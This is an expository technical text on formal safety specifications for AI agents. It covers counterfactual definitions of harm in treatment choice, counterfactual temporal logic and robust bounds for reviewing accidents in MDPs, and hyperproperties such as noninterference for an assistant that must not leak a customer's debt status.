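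## A treatment that must not harm the patient: counterfactual definitions of harm

Anyone who watches an entire run can tell whether it satisfied a temporal formula. Some requirements, such as "do not harm the patient", also depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients, and doctors have two treatments for it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% under both, so a reward for survival scores them equally. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. They cite no evidence that doctors do this, but the preference is easy to understand.

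### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Richens and colleagues build a structural causal model of the example, in which the random terms are three independent facts about each patient. With probability 0.5 the patient is robust, which means that she survives the disease untreated. With probability 0.4 she is resistant to treatment 1, and with probability 0.2 she is allergic to treatment 2. The equation for survival has three cases:

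- an untreated patient survives if she is robust;
- a patient on treatment 1 survives if she is robust or not resistant;
- a patient on treatment 2 survives if she is not allergic.

Treatment 1 therefore fails only in the 20% of patients (0.4 × 0.5) who are resistant and not robust. Treatment 2 fails in the 20% who are allergic.

We can use such a model to answer three kinds of question. An observational question is about what happened, such as how many of the patients who took treatment 2 survived. We can answer it from hospital records, but if doctors tend to give the treatment to stronger patients, the treatment will look better in the records than it is. An interventional question is about what would happen if we changed something, such as how many patients would survive if doctors gave everyone treatment 2. To answer it, we replace the equation that determines who gets which treatment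 with a fixed value, which is what a randomised trial does in practice. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular patient who took treatment 2 and died would have lived without it. Answering it takes three steps.

1. Infer the random terms from what happened. The patient died on treatment 2, so she was allergic. Her death tells us nothing about whether she was robust, so that probability is still 0.5.
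2. Change the action, here to no treatment.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred terms. An untreated patient survives if she is robust, so this one would have lived with probability 0.5.

If a patient died on treatment 1, the first step shows that she was resistant and not robust, so she would have died anyway. Applying the procedure to every patient divides them into four groups.

| Compared with no treatment, the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
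|---|---|---|
| lives either way | 50% | 40% |
| lives only if treated | 30% | 40% |
| dies only if treated | 0% | 10% |
| dies either way | 20% | 10% |

### A definition of harm

Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a baseline action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

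where U is the patient's utility and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the baseline action might have produced. The three-step procedure supplies the probabilities. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

With a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the baseline. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from its utility. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. A designer could also use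 the definition as a safety specification by requiring an expected harm of at most 0.01, which only treatment 1 meets.

Penalising variance leads to different choices from penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance rescales or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't change the variance. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once λ is above about 12.

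### Why no reward for outcomes is enough

A designer who knows the figures in the table could write an ordinary reward function that ranks treatment 1 first, for example by scoring a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1. But no such reward function is reliable once the environment changes. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less harm. Their Theorem 4 shows that for any objective that averages a score for the context, action and actual outcome, some change in how outcomes arise will make the objective favour or permit a strictly harmful action. The theorem assumes that the patient's utility depends at least partly on the outcome, not only on the action.

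To see why, suppose that in a second population treatment 1 cures everyone who would otherwise die but kills two-fifths of robust patients, while treatment 2 works as before. Survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with either one, but treatment 1 now harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms 10%. Because the survival rates are the same as in the first population, any reward function gives each treatment the same expected value in both populations. Ranking treatment 1 higher therefore leads to the more harmful choice in the second population, ranking treatment 2 higher leads to it in the first, and ranking them equally permits it in both. Retraining the agent doesn't help, because the fault is in the objective.

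The proof assumes that the agent must choose between such a pair of options. If the agent could also withhold treatment, a reward for always withholding it would never count as strictly harmful, even though half the patients would die, because the baseline causes no harm by definition.

This limit is stricter than the one for the robot that had to be able to return. An ordinary reward function could express that requirement once the designer knew the transition function. Here the transition function isn't enough, because it is the same for both populations if the state records only the treatment and whether the patient lives. A PCTL formula can't distinguish the two populations either. The designer could add robustness to the state and penalise treatments that kill robust patients, but that would write part of the causal model into the state.

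### What a trial can show

Suppose we know only the results of an ideal trial, in which 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive. Let h be the percentage who die only if treated. Then 50 − h percent live either way, 30 + h percent live only if treated, and 20 − h percent die either way. None of these percentages can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 20. In general, if p is the survival rate with treatment and q the rate without it, the share harmed lies between max(0, q − p) and min(1 − p, q). *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows this in different notation.

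A larger trial would not narrow this range, because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment. A verifier with only the trial results would have to consider every causal model that fits them, so neither treatment would pass a 1% limit on harm. Choosing between the models requires knowing how the treatments work.

A test for the allergy would let doctors calculate how often treatment 2 harms patients. Among allergic patients, nobody survives on the treatment and half survive without it, so both bounds equal 50%. Among the others, everyone survives on the treatment, so both bounds are 0. Overall, the treatment harms exactly 10% of patients. But doctors with such a test could also do better by giving treatment 2 to everyone who isn't allergic and treatment 1 to the rest. In the model, 96% of patients would then survive, and the doctors could work this out from ordinary survival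 rates.

Records of what patients choose for themselves can also help. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain a result of this kind by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. Suppose 90% of patients survive when they choose freely between treatment and no treatment, but a trial shows that only 80% would survive if everyone were treated. Then at least 10% of patients must have survived untreated but would have died if treated. This inference holds only if the trial and the records describe the same population.

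When the true harm is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising its upper bound. This makes the agent at least as averse to harm as the designer intended, but it can also lead to more deaths. Both treatments have an upper bound of 20%, so they receive the same penalty. Treating a patient scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, and withholding treatment scores 0.5. When λ is above 1.5, the agent therefore withholds even treatment 1, which harms nobody, and 30 more patients in every 100 die.

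### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, with random terms for differences in response. The baseline is no drug.

The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting a loss of 0.2% of the maximum benefit halved the expected harm, and accepting a loss of 2% reduced it by 90%.

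These percentages make the harm look larger than it is. With the parameters in the paper, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is only about 0.005 points. About 0.4% of patients would have done better without the drug. The 90% reduction therefore removes about 0.005 points of harm but gives up about 0.2 points of benefit, and only an agent with a very large λ would accept that trade. Richens and colleagues defend a large λ by arguing that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. The result also depends on the model's assumption that one part of a patient's random variation would be the same at every dose, and so cancels out of the harm calculation. Ordinary trials can't test this assumption.

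The paper then changes the model so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses. An objective that penalises variance favoured lower, less harmful doses in the original model, but it now picks a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average effect.

### Disputes over the baseline and pre-empted causes

The 10% figure for treatment 2 comes from comparing it with no treatment. If guidelines required treatment 1 and a doctor gave nothing, the natural baseline would be treatment 1, and leaving everyone untreated would harm 30% of patients.

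Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to defining harm by comparison with a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. The doctor has harmed her, but the definition gives zero harm if the standard drug is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question being asked and needn't be what the doctor ought to do. Taking no drug is the right default for asking whether the drug itself is harmful. This answers the objection, but it means that a safety specification has to name its default.

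Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below this default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they change the action and may hold some other facts as they actually were.

They need this freedom to handle cases where one cause pre-empts another. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have died of the disease without treatment, so the treatment makes no difference to whether these patients live. But it kills them before the disease can. If we remove the treatment and hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them, they live, so the treatment caused their deaths.

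*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, therefore takes a cure as the default and counts treatment 2 as harming all of the 20% of patients who die on it. It also finds that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. By the same reasoning, withholding treatment harms 46%.

| Share of patients harmed | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
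|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, baseline no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Richens and colleagues, baseline treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Beckers and colleagues, default a cure | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues argue that in medicine, a treatment is normally described as less effective, rather than harmful, for patients who would have done better on another. That seems right for comparing drugs, though they accept that a doctor who could tell which treatment would save a patient might be expected to use it.

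*Quantifying Harm* objects that if the baseline is no treatment, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody, so withholding treatment would be preferable to treatment 2. This holds for an agent that only minimises harm, but an agent that maximises U − λh still prefers treatment 2 to no treatment until λ exceeds 3.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption differently, by letting the modeller leave certain causal routes out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because there is no rule for which routes to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply that different routes correspond to different questions, and that a single rule gives wrong answers. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier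 instead. Under the rival definition, we can imagine the rescue while still assuming that the second sharpshooter did not fire. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded.

The rival definition also depends on the modeller's choices. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, an autonomous car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a crash that would have injured him more. They say the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes this option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues claim to show exactly what the two sides in such a dispute disagree about, but not to settle it.

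### Whether decisions should use counterfactuals at all

Dawid and Senn think doctors should ignore these counterfactuals when they choose treatments. They are responding to Pearl and his colleague Scott Mueller, who want doctors to consider the probabilities that a treatment will save or kill a patient. Dawid and Senn would treat a patient if treatment raises her chance of recovery, given what the doctor knows about her. When applied to everyone, this rule produces at least as many recoveries as any other.

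Suppose only treatment 2 is available, and the doctor gives it only if the share of patients it saves exceeds (1 + λ) times the share it kills. *Quantifying Harm* attributes a rule of this form to Mueller and Pearl, although they don't state one explicitly. The treatment saves 40% and kills 10%, so with λ = 4 the doctor withholds it, and survival falls from 80% to 50%. This is a strong objection to a large λ, but it doesn't apply to the original choice between treatments 1 and 2, where survival is equal and using harm to break the tie doesn't reduce it.

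Sarvet and Stensrud also argue from medical ethics that a doctor meets the standard of due care by prescribing a treatment that trials have found as good as the alternative, even if it kills some patients whom the alternative would have saved and saves as many others. They therefore propose a second definition, interventionist harm, under which a treatment harms a patient if it lowers her expected utility given her known characteristics. By this definition, treatment 2 harms nobody in the example unless doctors can test for the allergy.

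Mueller and Pearl strongly objected to the idea that a rational decision maker could use the interventionist view alone. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the two analyses always agree about harm, so people on both sides would make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". The choice between treatment 2 and no treatment can't be such a setting if one side gives harm a weight of λ = 4.

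Sarvet and Stensrud's earlier paper contains a precise condition for when a counterfactual objective needs only trial results. Let δ be the gain in utility from treating a member of each of the four groups in the first table. The trial leaves h unknown, and raising h by one percentage point adds a point to each of the groups that die or live only if treated, and takes a point from each of the other two. The total gain is therefore independent of h exactly when

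δ(dies only if treated) + δ(lives only if treated) = δ(lives either way) + δ(dies either way)

If a life saved counts as +1, a life taken as −(1 + λ) and the other groups as 0, survival rates are enough to calculate a treatment's average score only when λ = 0. Giving harm any extra weight requires information that survival rates don't contain.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that the option not taken for a patient has a definite outcome. If chance events after the treatment decide whether she lives, there may be no fact about what would have happened without it. This objection is weaker where stable traits such as allergies determine the outcome. They also accept that both outcomes can be known in a fully understood deterministic system. A simulator is another exception, because a program can store its random numbers and rerun the same case with a different action.

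## An accident under review: counterfactual queries about a sequence of decisions

After a real robot hits an obstacle, an investigator wants to know whether another policy would have avoided it in the same circumstances. A safety rule might, for example, require the company to withdraw a policy if an approved alternative would probably have prevented the accident. The investigator has a record of the run and perhaps a model that gives the probability of each transition, but she doesn't have stored random numbers that would let her rerun the accident in a simulator.

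Running the alternative many times from the same starting point doesn't answer the counterfactual query, because the accident may have followed an unusual series of slips that new runs would hardly ever reproduce.

### A logic with a change in the past

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced PCFTL, or probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic. It extends a relative of PCTL in which every temporal operator has a deadline, and it replaces the probability operator with

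I@t.P≥p(φ)

Here I is a change to the system, usually a different policy, that takes effect t steps before the end of the record. The formula is true if, given the record, φ evaluated from the moment of the change would have held with probability at least p. Three kinds of probability are special cases of this formula.

| Change I | t | Probability of φ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Ordinary: the robot carries on from its present state with its present policy |
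| New policy | 0 | Interventional: the robot switches policy now |
| New policy | 5 | Counterfactual: the robot had switched five steps ago and met the same circumstances |

The record contains no evidence about slips after it ends, so the model samples later slips afresh. This matters when a requirement covers more steps than the record. Suppose the robot must stay safe for twenty steps, and neither the recorded run nor its replay under the new policy hits anything in the first ten. The two policies look equally safe so far, but one may have left the robot in a much better position for the next ten steps.

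A further operator gives the difference that a change makes to a probability. The logic can also express what Kazemi and Paoletti call a regret monitor:

∅@t.P<p(G[a,b] safe) → I@t.P≥p(G[a,b] safe)

The symbol ∅ means no change, and G[a,b] means "always between steps a and b". The formula means that if, from t steps ago, the robot's own policy gives a probability below p of staying safe between steps a and b, then the other policy would have given a probability of at least p. When the record covers that whole period, the first probability is 1 if the robot stayed safe and 0 if it didn't.

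Because the monitor is an "if … then" statement, it is also true whenever nothing went wrong. An investigator who wants only the accidents that the other policy would have prevented should replace the arrow with "and".

### From transition probabilities to equations

To settle which slips would have recurred under another policy, Kazemi and Paoletti translate the MDP into a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and a random term. They use a construction that Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed in 2019. At each step, every possible next state s receives the score

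log P(s | state, action) + Gₛ

and the robot moves to the state with the highest score. Each Gₛ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can generate as −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The winning states then occur with exactly the probabilities in the MDP. In a replay with a different action, the probabilities in the scores change but the noise stays the same.

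The record doesn't determine the noise, because many values would have led to the same next state. A program therefore samples it:

1. For each recorded step, draw a set of Gumbel numbers, and discard it if it doesn't lead to the state the robot actually reached. Repeat until one set fits.
2. Rerun the robot from the moment of the change, using the new policy and the noise that fits. Draw new noise once the rerun passes the end of the record.
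3. Check whether the rerun satisfies φ. Repeat the whole procedure, and take the share of reruns that do.

Reproducing a step that had probability 0.2 takes five draws on average, and reproducing a one-in-10,000 accident takes 10,000. Both require far less sampling than waiting for a complete run to repeat.

To test a limit such as "at least 0.9", the program keeps doing reruns until there is strong enough evidence that the limit is met or that it isn't, so clear cases need few reruns. Kazemi and Paoletti's procedure excludes formulas that nest one counterfactual inside another, because the number of reruns would grow exponentially with the depth of nesting.

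### What the grid tests could show

Kazemi and Paoletti first tried the method on a 4 by 4 grid, where a robot had to reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, the robot took a random action other than the one its policy chose. They recorded runs under a deliberately unsafe policy and asked how the optimal policy would have done. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time using 100 recorded runs, with 20 samples of the noise. The optimal policy would have succeeded more often than the recorded one, but its success rate would have been lower if it had taken over one step later.

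As a check, they compared these counterfactual success rates with those of the optimal policy in new runs and found the two distributions indistinguishable. This shows that the sampling works, but not that Gumbel noise is the right choice, because the counterfactual probability, averaged over all the runs that might have occurred, equals the interventional one under any causal model that reproduces the transition probabilities. An investigator has to explain a single run, and for a single run the choice of model can change the answer.

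The second test used four environments from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In one, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In all four, the recorded policy was the good one, a neural network trained for 10 million steps, and the alternative was a network trained for 200 steps. The alternative took over either at the start of a 50-step record or ten steps in.

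In all eight cases, the program concluded that the trained network met a 90% success threshold and that the other would not have. It needed at most 125 samples for the first conclusion and 50 for the second. The tests show that the procedure is fast and works with neural networks, but the correct verdicts were obvious in advance.

### One record, three explanations

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, where it crashes with probability 0.2, or on the right, where it crashes with probability 0.1. It went left and crashed. Whether it would also have crashed on the right depends on why these crashes happen.

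Gusts of wind might be the cause. A gust from the left pushes the robot into the obstacle as it passes on the left, and a gust from the right does so on the other side, so no single gust would cause a crash on both sides. The two sides might instead have separate patches of loose gravel that shift independently. Or the floor might sometimes be slippery, with more room to recover on the right, so that any floor slippery enough to cause a crash on the right would also cause one on the left.

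| Cause | Crash on both sides | Left only | Right only | Neither | Chance of a crash on the right, given one on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing gusts | 0% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Separate gravel | 2% | 18% | 8% | 72% | 10% |
| Slippery floor | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

The answer can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on the explanation. It can't be higher because crashes on both sides can't be more common than crashes on the right.

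If the investigator requires the alternative to have had at least an 80% chance of avoiding the crash, passing on the right qualifies in the first two cases but not in the third. All three cases have the same MDP, so no reward function, PCTL formula or further test run can distinguish them, just as none could distinguish the two populations of patients.

When there are only two outcomes, Gumbel noise always gives the answer for the slippery floor. The robot crashes if the noise for "crash" exceeds the noise for "safe" by more than a threshold, which is log 4 (about 1.39) on the left and log 9 (about 2.20) on the right. The same difference between the two noise terms decides both cases. Any difference large enough to cause a crash on the right also causes one on the left, and these differences account for half of the crashes on the left.

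Kazemi and Paoletti favour Gumbel noise because it has counterfactual stability, which means that changing the action can replace the observed outcome with another only if the change makes the other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. They point out that a simpler method, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next states and draws one random point, lacks this property and gives answers that depend on the order of the states.

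Stability is a reasonable assumption for the slippery floor. A robot that passes safely on the left would also have been safe on the right, where crashes are rarer. But the assumption is false for the gusts, since a wind from the right is harmless on the left and causes a crash on the right. The investigator can't tell from the transition probabilities which case she is in.

### Bounds over every compatible model

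An investigator can calculate the range of answers over all the causal models that fit, instead of choosing one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) starts from a general method that treats each possible value of the noise as a table listing the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model is then a probability distribution over these tables, and an optimiser searches the distributions that match the MDP's transition probabilities for the lowest and highest answers. But even a 4 by 4 grid with four actions has 16⁶⁴ tables, or about 10⁷⁷.

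Lally and colleagues prove that this search reduces to short formulas, because each bound depends only on the transition probabilities of the recorded action and of the alternative. Let p be the probability of the recorded outcome, and let q be the ordinary probability of some outcome under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

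For the robot, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, which gives the range from 0 to 0.5.

These wide ranges grow even wider over a long run, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. They impose the first, counterfactual stability, only on the observed transition. (Imposing it on a safe pass as well would force the answer to be 0.5 here.) Under the second, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than it ordinarily is, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely.

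They motivate monotonicity with a small MDP. From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the record shows a move to state 1. From state 1, the next state is 0 or 2, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The recorded move gives no reason to shift these probabilities towards either state, since 0 and 2 were equally likely from state 0. Yet Gumbel noise changes them to 0.35 and 0.65 in the counterfactual, while the two assumptions keep them at 0.4 and 0.6.

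That criticism of Gumbel noise is fair, but monotonicity can be wrong too. For the robot, it narrows the range to between 0.1 and 0.5, which excludes the case with gusts. In that case, a crash on the left is evidence of wind from the left, so it makes a crash on the right less likely than usual. Lally and colleagues let a domain expert drop either assumption, and in their tests dropping both reduced precision only slightly. In a grid world with very unpredictable moves, the average width of the bounds was 0.55 with both assumptions and 0.65 with neither. In a model of sepsis treatment, the widths were 0.138 and 0.140.

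Together, the bounds for every step of a record form an interval counterfactual MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. An algorithm can then find the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Across 100 recorded runs, the average worst-case reward of these policies was −81 in the unpredictable grid, compared with −230 for policies based on Gumbel noise. For sepsis, the figures were 1,660 and −85.

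The robust policies maximise this measure, so they were bound to do at least as well on it, and only the size of the gap is informative. For one sepsis record that ended badly, the Gumbel policy did better on average across randomly chosen models, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

With bounds, the investigator has three possible verdicts instead of two. Under both assumptions, the robot would have had between a 50% and a 90% chance of avoiding the crash if it had gone right. A rule that requires at least a 40% chance is met, and one that requires 95% is not. Whether a rule that requires 80% is met depends on facts that the model doesn't contain.

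### When the probabilities are estimates

The figures 0.2 and 0.1 would come from test runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to transition probabilities known only as ranges. Suppose the crash probability is between 0.15 and 0.25 on the left and between 0.08 and 0.12 on the right. With both assumptions, the chance that the robot would also have crashed on the right is between 0.08 and 0.8. The upper limit is the highest probability for the right divided by the lowest for the left (0.12 / 0.15).

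If the estimated ranges contain the true MDP with at least 90% probability, the counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual MDP with at least that probability. The paper assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but the method also works if she infers them from data, given a minimum probability for any possible transition.

One experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In a fairly predictable grid world, the researchers asked how much reward an optimal policy would have collected in 100 runs recorded under a worse policy. The optimal policy's true average reward was 333.

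| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact values | 249 | 387 |

More data closes most of the gap between the first row and the last. The remaining range of 138 points comes from not knowing the causal model, and no amount of such data would reduce it.

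The paper also looks for the fewest actions that would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward, whichever model is correct. This is close to what an investigator means by the decisions that caused an accident. In one recorded run, a robot walked into a fire. If only one action may change, the computed policy turns the robot back towards the start at the second step. Most reruns then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. If two may change, the policy replaces the move that led into the fire, and over 60% of reruns reach the goal. The decision to blame therefore depends on the outcome used for comparison.

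Policies based on Gumbel noise often underestimated how many changes were necessary. The robust method can overestimate the number, because its worst case may combine transition probabilities that no single causal model would produce. It also works with expected rewards, and the researchers leave general temporal formulas to future work, so an investigator can't yet check every PCFTL formula against all compatible models.

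### Counterfactuals without probabilities

Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, instead use David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, in which "if φ had held, ψ would have held" is true if ψ holds in the possible worlds that satisfy φ and are otherwise most similar to the actual one. In their version, the worlds are infinite trajectories, and a temporal formula defines which are possible. One trajectory is closer to the record than another if its differences from the record are a proper subset of the other's.

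Their example is a lift that moves between the bottom and middle floors forever. The counterfactual "If it had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor" is true because the lift reaches the top no matter when the two moves occur.

Trajectories cause two difficulties for Lewis's definitions. First, there may be no closest trajectory. If the lift had eventually moved only downwards, it could have started doing so after the first cycle or any later one, and a later start is always closer to the actual trajectory because it leaves more of the record unchanged. The definition therefore has to consider infinite sequences of ever closer trajectories.

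Second, some changes are not comparable. The lift could have moved up twice by changing its second action or its fourth, and neither change contains the other. Under Lewis's "would", the consequence needs to hold along only one chain. The statement "it would have reached the top two steps after the start" is therefore true, even though changing the fourth action gets the lift there later. Finkbeiner and Siber add a stronger "would" that requires the consequence along every chain, and a matching "might" that requires it along only one.

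Whether the robot would have crashed on the right depends on which facts count towards similarity. If only actions count, a safe pass on the right and a crash on the right are equally close to what happened, so the robot might or might not have crashed there, and neither "it would have crashed" nor "it would have been safe" is true. If the wind is part of the trajectory and also counts, the closest trajectories have the same gust, and the robot would have been safe. If the crash itself counts, the robot would have crashed on the right too. The designer's choice of similarity relation thus has the same role as the choice of noise in a causal model, although here the choice is written down as part of the specification.

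In return, a program can settle these questions exactly, without sampling. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that if temporal formulas define both the possible trajectories and the similarity relation, it is decidable whether a formula in their logic is true of a given trajectory that ends in a repeating loop, and whether any trajectory could make it true. The proofs translate each counterfactual into a logic that can compare several trajectories at once. The general procedure needs an amount of computation that grows extremely fast with the complexity of the formula, so Finkbeiner and Siber suggest using simpler languages such as LTL in practice.

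## An assistant that must not leak a secret: hyperproperties

Suppose a bank's assistant answers shops' questions about the bank's customers. It knows who is in debt and must not reveal this. A shop asks about one customer, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss her account. The reply is harmless if the assistant would have said the same about a customer without debts, but it reveals the secret if the assistant refuses only when a customer is in debt. The conversation is identical in both cases, so nobody can find the leak by reading it.

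### Properties of sets of trajectories

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish two kinds of requirement. A trace property is a set P of permitted trajectories. A system whose possible trajectories form the set T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so we can check each trajectory separately. "The system may not write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted sets of trajectories, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Whether one trajectory is acceptable can then depend on what else the system might do. We can restate any trace property as a hyperproperty by letting H be the set of all subsets of P, but we can't restate every hyperproperty as a trace property.

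Their main example is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for computers shared by people with different security clearances. If we delete every command from users with high clearance, users with low clearance must still see exactly what they saw before. As a hyperproperty, noninterference requires that for every trajectory in T, T also contains one with no secret inputs and the same public events. So the assistant may refuse to discuss a customer in debt only if it also refuses when it has no information about debts.

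Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which extends LTL with the quantifiers ∀π ("for every trajectory π") and ∃π ("for some trajectory π"). A formula can then refer to several trajectories at once:

∀π ∀π′ (in(π) = in(π′) → G(out(π) = out(π′)))

Here "in" stands for the public inputs at the start and "out" for the public outputs at each step. The formula requires any two trajectories with equal public inputs to have equal public outputs at every step, whatever the secrets are. Clarkson and colleagues call this observational determinism, because the system must look deterministic to anyone who sees only its public inputs and outputs. If the system really is deterministic and receives all its inputs at the start, the formula expresses noninterference.

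A program that copies a secret number into a public variable violates the formula. So does one that never copies the number but sets the public variable to 1 if the secret is 0 and to 0 otherwise. A program that counts down from the secret number to zero and outputs nothing satisfies the formula, yet anyone who times it can estimate the number. The designer has to decide whether the timing of a reply counts as an output.

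### Running two copies side by side

Two finite trajectories with the same public inputs and different public outputs are enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if k finite trajectories are always enough to prove that a system violates it. They show that a system satisfies such a requirement exactly when k copies of the system, running in parallel, satisfy an ordinary safety property.

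To check the assistant, a program builds a model in which each state is a pair of states, one for each copy. It gives both copies the same question but allows their secrets to differ, then searches for a reachable pair in which the replies differ. The path to such a pair shows the developer how the leak happens. If the search finds none, the model has no leak of this kind. The paired model can be much larger than the original, since 1,000 states give up to a million pairs. Some requirements need more than two copies. If a system stores a secret in k pieces, each harmless on its own, checking that it never outputs all k pieces across all its runs requires k copies.

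This method doesn't work for every hyperproperty. Goguen and Meseguer's version requires every trajectory to have a matching one, and no finite set of observed runs can refute this, because the matching run may not have been observed yet. HyperLTL can express requirements of this form, and model checking remains decidable, but it takes more computation each time a formula switches between "for every" and "for some". Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype whose running time was exponential in the size of the program, which they call impractical for real programs.

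Observational determinism is also too strict for an assistant that chooses its words at random. If the assistant tosses a coin to pick one of two refusals, it reveals nothing about the secret, but the outputs of two runs may differ. A designer might instead require only that the set of possible replies not depend on the secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It meets this weaker requirement, because both outputs are possible whatever the bit is. But if a developer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. Removing trajectories can't make a system violate a trace property, because it never adds a bad trajectory. It can't make a system violate observational determinism either.

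This matters for agents that learn, because training often makes a random policy more deterministic. The weaker requirement also ignores probabilities. An assistant that outputs the secret bit 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise would satisfy it. A randomised assistant therefore needs a requirement that compares output probabilities across secrets, as in the next case.

### Four policies and one coin

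Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the assistant outputs a single bit. It can always output 0, always output 1, output the secret, or output the opposite of the secret. The first two policies are safe, but the last two reveal the secret to anyone who knows which policy the assistant follows.

Let w(s, o) be the score of a trajectory with secret s and output o. Each policy's expected score is the average of two values of w.

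| Policy | Expected score | Leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | ½ · w(0, 0) + ½ · w(1, 0) | No |
| Always 1 | ½ · w(0, 1) + ½ · w(1, 1) | No |
| The secret | ½ · w(0, 0) + ½ · w(1, 1) | Yes |
| Its opposite | ½ · w(0, 1) + ½ · w(1, 0) | Yes |

The safe policies' scores add up to half the sum of all four numbers, and so do the leaking policies' scores. Because the totals are equal, the safe policies can't both score higher than both leaking ones, as in Abel and colleagues' two-state example. Giving the reward a memory doesn't help, because the score can already depend on the whole trajectory. For example, a reward for outputting 0 gives "always 0" a score of 1, but it gives both leaking policies ½ and "always 1" only 0, so the leaking policies score higher than one of the safe ones.

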